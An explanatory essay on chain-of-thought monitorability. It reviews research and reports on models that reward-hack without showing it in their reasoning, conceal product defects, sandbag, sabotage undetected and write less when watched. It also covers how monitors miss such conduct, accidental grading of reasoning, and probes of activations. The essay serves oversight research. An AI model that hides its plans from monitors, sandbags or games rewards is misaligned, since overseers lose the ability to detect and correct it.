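If only a conflict with a reasoning reward did harm, developers could protect the chain of thought by never scoring it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained three openly available models with no reward on the reasoning at all. For each of three tasks, they trained one version on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a reward that contradicted them:

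| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Going over the limit |
| Judging two responses | Score them fairly (people had rated them equal) | Preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude |
| Programming | Pass all the tests | Passing some tests but not all |

The models trained with the faulty reward learned to hack it in 59% to 100% of their attempts, depending on the task and model. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that monitored their reasoning, flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the writing task, a model might reason about keeping to the word limit and then write three times that many words.

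Baker and colleagues' unpenalised agent also had a faulty reward, yet it announced nearly all its cheating. One likely reason is that an agent has to find and edit a test file to cheat, which takes some planning, whereas a model can write too much or favour Gemini without planning. The title of Yan and Hewitt's paper slightly overstates the finding. A model that doesn't yet hack has no hack to mention, so the experiments show that training can instil a hack that never appears in the text, not that it removes information that was there before. No developer would reward a program for failing a test, so the programming reward is an extreme stand-in for bad tests.

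Their proposed remedy relies on models' tendency to reason mostly about what is in the prompt. They collect a model's high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from different stages of training and have a language model guess what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most helps an untrained model to earn reward, then add it to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure, and a programming model would now write that it needed to produce a buggy solution. This makes the hack visible but doesn't stop the model from learning it, so a developer still has to read the reasoning, or the guess itself, and correct the reward.

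### Training that helps without trying to

When the reward is sound, ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI saw monitorability rise early in its large training runs and then level off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, looked for the same effect in two small models, training them on tasks with checkable answers and rewarding only correctness and format. The table gives the change in the monitorability score, averaged over both models:

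| Training tasks | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following detailed instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types except following instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated, since they use the best result within the first 300 steps, and some of those peaks will be luck. The choice of tasks still made a clear difference. Models that trained on other tasks for 600 steps and then on following instructions for another 600 scored higher (0.64 and 0.57) than models without the instruction training (0.54 and 0.42). Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor, and training on very hard problems brought almost no gain.

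Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. The models' answers did not depend more on the written reasoning than before. Most of the tests relied on hints in the prompt, so a model that reads the prompt more closely may simply mention hints more often. Mentioning hints is useful, but it may not help a monitor find a plan that the prompt never suggested.

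### Grading the reasoning by accident

By 2026, leading developers knew about the risk of training on the chain of thought. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to make clear that it had continued to refrain from doing so. But in April 2026, it disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview that an error had let the reward code see the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the known cases:

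| Model | Reasoning exposed to the reward | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Extent not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of episodes | A separate technical error |

Exposure means that whatever computed the reward could have reacted to the reasoning, whether or not it punished any particular thought. According to AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic was unsure how much effect this had but acknowledged that it might have influenced the model's opaque reasoning and its ability to keep secrets.

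Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that the larger error was easy to find. It affected 8% of episodes, so somebody who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. The same inspection would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. A developer can also test for exposure automatically by changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable checking process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its argument that the model was safe, so the company may have taken more care over the things it did rely on.

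In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training runs, and found that it had made them too. Language models that graded the outputs of several recent models had also seen those models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account.

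OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage, for three reasons. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and when OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, it found the score unaffected, though it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also ran experiments that put deliberate pressure on the reasoning, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change.

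Redwood mostly agrees, and its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had. His remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), and the monitorability score would hardly change. But if the training run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, about 150 million of them would still have come under this pressure, perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the wish.

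The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind at perhaps 3%. If one did, a monitor could probably still catch a harmful action that the model had to plan in writing. But the monitor would miss early evidence that the model had bad goals, and other models trained on that model's outputs could learn the same suppression. He also finds it very plausible that other influences, including the effect of output rewards on reasoning, did more harm than the accident. He notes that several of OpenAI's assurances rest on evidence it did not publish, so a reader who didn't trust the company would have little reason to accept its conclusion.

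### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

So far, the advice to developers has mostly been to leave the chain of thought alone. If other parts of training damage it anyway, developers may want to repair it. One idea is to reward a model when a monitor judges it correctly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the model 4 points when the monitor correctly flags the target behaviour, 0 when it correctly flags nothing, and −2 when the monitor is wrong. If the target behaviour is sandbagging, a model that sandbags openly earns 4 points, while one that answers correctly earns at most 0. The method has no separate reward for accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that it does not guarantee the model stays accurate.

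Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor and no definition of misbehaviour. It favours reasoning from which one can predict the model's own output. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The same model then calculates how probable each output would have been after each attempt's reasoning:

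*reward = log (probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that output after all the attempts' reasoning) ÷ length of the output*

The average of this quantity estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. Suppose the shop's agent makes four attempts at the failing test, and in one of them it writes code that special-cases the test. With invented probabilities, and before dividing by length, that attempt would earn:

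| Its reasoning | Probability of the special-case code after this reasoning | After each of the other three | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the plan to return 4.97 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| General remarks about rounding | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The agent does better by stating its plan, and it isn't penalized for admitting to a hack, so it doesn't have the incentive that led Baker and colleagues' agent to hide its plans.

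But reasoning can predict a model's output without being readable. If the agent wrote "let me think carefully" before every special case and at no other time, its reasoning would predict the output very well and mean nothing to the maintainer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), shows that mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a monitor may be unable to extract the information. The new method therefore penalises the model if its outputs after a given piece of reasoning drift too far from what the original model would have produced after the same reasoning. The original model wouldn't special-case a test just because it had written "let me think carefully", so the penalty discourages this kind of private code.

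The method also focuses training on the least informative reasoning. It treats all rewards above the 75th percentile in each group of attempts as equal, so the model can't raise its score by making its clearest reasoning clearer.

Monitorability can then improve in two ways, and the reward does not favour either. The agent may keep special-casing the test but say so, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation. Or it may switch to an honest fix, with reasoning that matches it, which they call replacement.

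### Three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning they had first made worse. They trained OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which cut its typical reasoning on science questions from 681 tokens to 230. A language model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on general-knowledge questions and 24% on competition mathematics. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability is too generous for this model. An appendix table also gives the repaired model 3.47 on the science questions, slightly below the damaged model's 3.48 in the main text. The scores may come from separate gradings, but the discrepancy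 makes the recovery percentages less convincing.

The next case is close to Baker and colleagues' experiment. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to pass the visible tests for short programs while evading a monitor that read its reasoning:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
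| Repaired without the penalty for drift | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

After the full repair, the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks, but there were far fewer of them, so unflagged hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. To find out what had changed, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. The unrepaired model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, up from 12.0% with its own reasoning. The improvement thus came almost entirely from better reasoning, and the unrepaired model could already turn such reasoning into correct code.

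In the last case, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent. It had been trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects. The documents also said that a monitor would read its reasoning and that developers might shut it down. It denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor recognised 39.5% of those denials as deceptive. After the repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of them, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of those denials. Denials that the monitor missed fell from about a third of these conversations to about 2%.

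The repair did not reduce accuracy by much in any of the standard tests, and mostly raised it slightly:

| GPT-OSS-120B | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | General (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, trained with the method | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained to reason briefly | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Trained to reason briefly, then repaired | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

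The method made the reasoning longer. On the science questions, the repaired model wrote about a third more tokens than it had before. When the researchers applied the method to the undamaged model, its average reasoning length grew from 71 sentences to 115. A developer who used the method could keep reasoning readable without cutting back on training, but would need more compute for every answer.

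### Whether this escapes the original problem

The method still puts pressure on the chain of thought, and a model could learn to satisfy it in unhelpful ways. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. But they checked whether the repaired model had become better at controlling its reasoning when instructed to, and found no meaningful increase after adjusting for length.

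One unhelpful way would be to write a draft of the output in the chain of thought. The draft would predict the final program as well as anything could, and the original model would also have copied it, so the penalty for drift wouldn't apply. The maintainer would then learn nothing from the reasoning that she couldn't learn from the code. In the programming test, the monitor saw only the reasoning, so a draft containing the hack would have improved the monitor's score. Testing the monitor with the code as well would show whether the repaired reasoning adds anything.

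The reward is also almost zero for stating a plan that the model follows every time. If the shop's agent special-cased the test in all four attempts, stating that plan would make the hack no more probable than it already was. The method may therefore do little about hacks like Yan and Hewitt's, where some models exceeded the word limit or preferred Gemini in every attempt. It should work best while a model hacks only some of the time, which is a reason to use it early.

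Anwar and colleagues damaged their models deliberately, and it is unclear whether the method would help with problems that arise on their own in stronger agents. They also haven't tested whether the repair lasts. A developer might use the method and then resume ordinary training with the same faulty tests and length penalties that had made the reasoning less informative.

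## Measuring what a model can do without writing its reasoning

Rewarding a model for informative reasoning can't make it need to reason in writing. If the shop's agent can work out a shortcut in its activations, it can leave the shortcut out of its chain of thought. If it can also control what it writes there, it can write about something else. Developers measure both abilities to get early warning that monitoring may stop working. OpenAI's measurements were reassuring in March 2026 but worrying by September.

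### Silent reasoning and control over wording

No-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Researchers often express it as a time horizon. They estimate how long each test task would take a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time when it must answer immediately.

The horizon roughly indicates how much a model could plan without a monitor seeing it. With a no-CoT horizon of three minutes, the shop's agent could easily think of special-casing the test, which would take a programmer seconds. Without writing its reasoning, it probably couldn't design a change that takes a cent from each of thousands of orders and survives an audit, which might take a programmer a day. With a horizon of several hours, it could leave much more of that plan unwritten.

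CoT controllability is how often a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought while still doing the task. For example, the maintainer could ask the agent to repair the function without using the word "rounding" in its reasoning. An agent that can do this might also be able to avoid mentioning that it is special-casing the test.

A high score on either measure doesn't prove that a model is concealing anything. A model may solve a problem without writing its reasoning because the problem is easy, just as people add seven and five in their heads, and a model that avoids a word on request is only following instructions. To hide a plan, a model would also need an incentive to hide it and some information about what the monitor looks for. Low scores don't prove that a model is safe either. The agent that Baker and colleagues penalised learned during training to leave its hacks out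 of its reasoning, which doesn't require a general ability to follow instructions about wording.

### Low controllability in March 2026

OpenAI and researchers at three universities built a set of more than 13,000 tasks to measure controllability. Each task takes a problem from an existing test, in a subject such as science or programming, and adds one instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding a keyword or ending every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

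OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) gives 13 models scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for following instructions in their chains of thought. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports the same range and lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic and several developers of openly available models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a highest score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none of the three accounts explains the difference. The Decoder also reports that most models scored below 10%, while the same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

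Models score low even though they understand the instruction. In one example from The Decoder, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation. It used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. Models probably follow instructions better in their answers than in their reasoning because developers train them to do so in answers but mostly not in reasoning.

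Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less when they reasoned for longer. Part of that drop comes from how control is scored. If an instruction applies to every sentence and a model breaks it in 1% of them, the model will comply throughout 50 sentences 61% of the time, but throughout 500 sentences less than 1% of the time. Keeping a plan out of a long chain of thought would be difficult for a similar reason, because one slip could be enough for a monitor to detect it.

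The researchers also measured the controllability of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, during RL on mathematics. Its score fell more than tenfold, which suggested that the training that improved models' reasoning also made it harder to manipulate.

Models gained a little control, up to four percentage points, when the researchers told them they were being monitored or evaluated. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would raise the score, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

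OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It acknowledged that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad goals on their own, rather than models that follow a user's instructions about style. It began publishing the score with new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters.

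### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the scores were very different. Financial Express gives these results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The score began rising before Astra, increasing more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing chains of thought of similar length is fair to the older models, but it may understate the practical difference, because Astra tends to write less for the same task and short reasoning is easier to control.

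OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that monitorability fell. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring. But in some cases, Astra wrote substantially less reasoning when it knew a monitor was reading, even though it hadn't been asked to evade it, and it shortened its reasoning more when it was doing something wrong. Some successful attacks in simulations contained no written reasoning, only actions.

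A monitor that reads only the chain of thought cannot detect an attack of that kind, but one that also has access to the actions can. OpenAI tested monitors with access to the reasoning, the actions, or both, and calls the last kind full-context monitors. These still caught most of the misconduct in its tests, and OpenAI uses them in practice, but they lost some effectiveness. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that full-context monitorability was significantly lower for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths.

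Observing a model's actions helps least with sandbagging, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. Researchers could still look for inconsistent results, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easier ones that need the same skills.

OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, which is reasoning hidden in text that seems to be about something else. It gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task, and a full-context monitor always detected the extra work. This is good evidence that Astra still has to write recognisable reasoning for some hard tasks. But the monitor was looking for unrelated mathematics, which is easier to recognise than a harmless-looking step towards sabotage, such as a list of the files that calculate prices.

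OpenAI also says that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour. For worse detection to explain the whole result, the detection rate would have had to fall by about half. That seems unlikely for misbehaviour that shows in actions, but it is harder to rule out for misbehaviour that shows mainly in the reasoning.

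The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that it evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### How much Astra can do without writing

Outside estimates of Astra's no-CoT horizon vary widely. AISI's tests on mathematics problems gave roughly 30 minutes, far higher than the figures for earlier OpenAI models. AISI warned that contamination may have inflated this result. If Astra's training data included the test problems, it could have recalled answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time and could not complete its tests of how well Astra could avoid monitoring when acting as an agent.

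A group of outside researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks from an existing test of no-CoT capability. To estimate a horizon, they fitted a curve to the results:

*success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, *h* is the horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%.

Astra solved at least 98% of the problems in ten of the sets, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Such results show that the horizon is longer than most of those tasks but don't show how much longer. The answer then depends heavily on how the researchers deal with the lack of harder tasks. For the 31 sets with very short answers, they got:

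| Treatment of the results | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 sets as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Ten imaginary sets added, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes |
| Sets on which Astra's results barely vary removed | 9 minutes |

In the first row, *k* is only 0.28, so the success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. If the true success rate for tasks near the horizon were 55% instead of 50%, the horizon would double. The imaginary failures make the curve steeper, but nobody knows whether Astra would really fail all such tasks, especially those that take a person only two or three hours.

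The researchers' own judgement is that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a margin of error that runs from under a minute to about an hour. The comparison of horizons is therefore weak, but the success rates show a clear improvement. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average was 19.5 percentage points higher. For example:

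| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Contamination could explain some of the gain on well-known science and mathematics questions. It is a less plausible explanation for the gain on chains of lookups, since researchers can easily generate new ones. Because the gains are uneven, a single horizon is of little use to someone designing a monitor. Astra's estimated horizon was about 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle but more than two hours for judging whether another agent's actions were sabotage. The shop's maintainer needs to know how much the agent can plan silently when it changes code.

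The researchers also added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each mathematics problem and still required Astra to answer immediately. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers are irrelevant to the problem, but the model does a round of computation for each one and can use those extra rounds to work on the answer. So a monitor can't necessarily tell from a long text what the model computed while processing it.

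### The dispute over recurrent depth

Two days before Astra's release, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the report was true, the architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

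The technique is called recurrent depth. In an ordinary Transformer, activations pass through each layer once per token, whereas in a recurrent-depth model, or looped Transformer, they pass through some layers several times before the model writes the token. The model can then do more steps of reasoning between tokens without more weights.

For example, a model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes for a calculation of 1,000 successive steps. If it sends its activations through 20 of those layers three times, each token gets 80 + 20 × 3 = 140 steps, and eight passes are enough. The model still needs written working memory, but less of it.

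A more radical design would carry the final activations from one token to the next without turning them into text. A model could then reason for any number of steps without writing anything. Researchers call this neuralese. Much of the alarm about Astra was about this possibility, but looping layers within a single token doesn't provide it. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

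OpenAI said that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model's computation depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the 1,000-step example, doubling the depth would lower the minimum number of passes from ten to five. That reduction matters, but a model would still have to write out some of its reasoning.

Pachocki's comparison doesn't settle how much depth increased from Sol to Astra, the change that mainly worries critics. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, that increase could be more than a factor of two. A limit on depth also doesn't limit how much useful work a better-trained model can do in each layer.

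The dispute was awkward for OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides had co-written the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, in which they asked developers to report changes of this kind. Pachocki (2026), who was one of them, wrote in *An Alien Mind* three days after Astra's release that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

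### Whether greater ability is enough to explain the decline

OpenAI's main explanation for the fall in monitorability was that Astra is more capable. Tomek Korbak, then at the company and the 2025 paper's first author, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and ruled out direct training pressure on the chain of thought and changes to the architecture. A more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it down and is better at following all kinds of instructions, including those about its reasoning, so greater capability would explain the results on both warning measures.

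Critics doubt that better silent thinking explains the whole decline. Astra's monitorability fell further than the trend across earlier models would suggest. The fall was also concentrated in tests where honest reasoning might count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or sabotage, while results on several others hardly changed. If Astra had only become better at thinking silently, one might expect its written reasoning to become less useful in every kind of test. But the tests with the largest declines may also have needed the least reasoning, which would produce the same pattern.

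Controllability also rose during Astra's training, although the March study had found that RL lowered it. One suggested reason is that recent training data contains many discussions of companies reading their models' chains of thought, from which a model could learn that monitors exist and what they look for. OpenAI's published explanation did not address this possibility.

These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't separate them by comparing released models because Sol and Astra differ in size, data, architecture and training. A developer would have to compare models that differ in only one of these respects.

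### OpenAI's study of November 2026

OpenAI addressed the causes on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied four factors and used the two warning measures as substitutes for monitorability itself:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Initial training on text | Models that predict text better reason better without a chain of thought |
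| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Data written by other models | Can increase controllability |

**Initial training.** Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, usually on a logarithmic scale:

*log-perplexity = average of −log (probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

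A lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

Such a small improvement in prediction could still require much more silent reasoning, because people often leave out their working when they write. To predict the total that follows "three notebooks at $1.95 each, with 15% off", a model has to calculate it before it writes the next token. Easy words leave little room for improvement, so further progress has to come increasingly from passages that omit the working.

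draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that better prediction consistently goes with greater no-CoT capability, and urges all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. This is mostly a correlation, and models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But there is a plausible mechanism behind it, and OpenAI's study points in the same direction.

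It also makes the explanation from general ability more precise. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little progress in initial training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. In the earlier period, models improved largely by learning to write long chains of thought, which monitors could read. When the improvement comes from initial training, more of the new ability works without written reasoning. Two equally capable models could therefore differ greatly in how much of their reasoning monitors can read. The figures are uncertain because OpenAI measured them on a small set of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens.

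If silent reasoning comes with better prediction, a developer can't easily remove it without making the model less capable. This is one reason Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes the proposal.

The study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, which supports the critics' general concern. This doesn't contradict Korbak's statement about Astra, since a real effect can still be too small in one model to explain much. Draganover argues that looping can add to whatever a model gains from better prediction. A developer who wanted to keep a model monitorable could therefore leave out such changes, but the gains from better prediction would remain.

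The finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability seems to conflict with the March result, in which controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. The March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, where a reward for correct answers gives no reason to keep obeying instructions about style. Leading developers train on many more kinds of task, and controllability may increase because practice at following detailed instructions in answers carries over to the reasoning.

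If so, the same training could have opposite effects on different tests. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on instructions made small models easier to monitor. A model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention a hint more often by default, but also hide it more successfully when asked to. A developer who tested only the default case would see an improvement and miss the model's greater ability to hide the hint.

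**Data written by other models.** Developers increasingly train new models on text from older ones. This text may include reasoning that an older model wrote to a specification, such as a particular style or length. A new model trained on it could come to treat its own reasoning as writing for a reader, which models have always controlled better than their reasoning. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a developer can increase controllability without scoring a chain of thought.

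The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, in some of the tests, models with greater control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Leaving out a word on request is much easier than hiding a whole plan from a monitor that can search for anything suspicious. OpenAI still concludes from the two measures together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get smarter.

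### Why developers benefit from unwritten reasoning

Developers could build models that are harder to monitor even if nobody wants that, because a model that does the same reasoning in fewer tokens saves the developer money and answers the user sooner.

The looped model with 140 steps per token shows how this could work. It does 40% more computation for each token than the model with 100. If that allows it to write half as many tokens, the total computation falls to 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 of what it was, a saving of 30%. The user's wait falls by about the same amount if each token takes 40% longer to produce. The monitor, meanwhile, has half as much text to read. (The halving is invented, and real savings would depend on the task and the hardware.)

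Astra is faster than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of tasks on an ordinary computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded 72.6% of the time, while Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded 65.7%. OpenAI doesn't attribute the time saved to unwritten reasoning. Astra may also have chosen better actions or made fewer mistakes that it had to correct.

Companies have an incentive to shorten a model's reasoning, even if that explains little of Astra's speed. As Инк points out, longer reasoning can raise costs and waiting times for a company that handles millions of requests. The company can measure the savings from shorter reasoning on every request, but it learns what its monitors have missed only from special tests or after something goes wrong.

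## Examining internal activations, and reconstructing what agents did

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, people who want to know how it reached a decision have to look for the rest in its activations. If agents have done damage, people have to work out what happened and why, usually from text and logs. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a detailed attempt to read activations, and three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing an attack by its agents.

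### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small calculation that estimates from a model's activations whether some property is present. To build one for special-cased tests, the developer of the online shop's agent would collect some runs in which the agent took the shortcut and others in which it made an honest repair. She would record the activations at the same layer and the same moment in each run, for instance just before the agent edits the function, and average each group. A new run then gets a score:

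*score = (shortcut average − honest average) · (new activation − midpoint between the averages)*

The dot means she multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Real activations have thousands of numbers per layer, but suppose there are only two. If the shortcut average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1) and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). Subtracting the midpoint from a new activation of (2.5, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The score is positive, so the run looks more like a shortcut.

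She then has to try the probe on runs she didn't use to build it, including unfamiliar kinds of task. If all her examples of shortcuts involved prices and all her examples of honest repairs involved dates, the probe may only detect prices. Even a probe that sorts every new run correctly may be picking up information the model carries but doesn't use.

### Changing the activation and watching the behaviour

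Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

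The researchers had one direction in the activations for "spider" and another for "ant". They measured how strongly the activation pointed in each direction, swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8. Over 50 questions of this type, with replacements chosen at random, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time.

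Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so that the animal swap changed the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was detectable in the activations during both tasks, so a probe could have given the same reading each time, whereas the swap showed that only the answer about the author depended on that representation.

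The shop agent's developer could remove the direction her probe had found and see whether the agent still returned 4.97. If the shortcut disappeared and the agent could still program normally, she would have good evidence that the direction contributed to the shortcut. If the shortcut remained, she would learn less, because the agent might hold the same information in another form.

### Putting activations into words

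A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words for any activation without needing examples of a property. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average the effects over 1,000 varied prompts to get a matrix, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step,

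*word scores = the model's output weights × J × activation*

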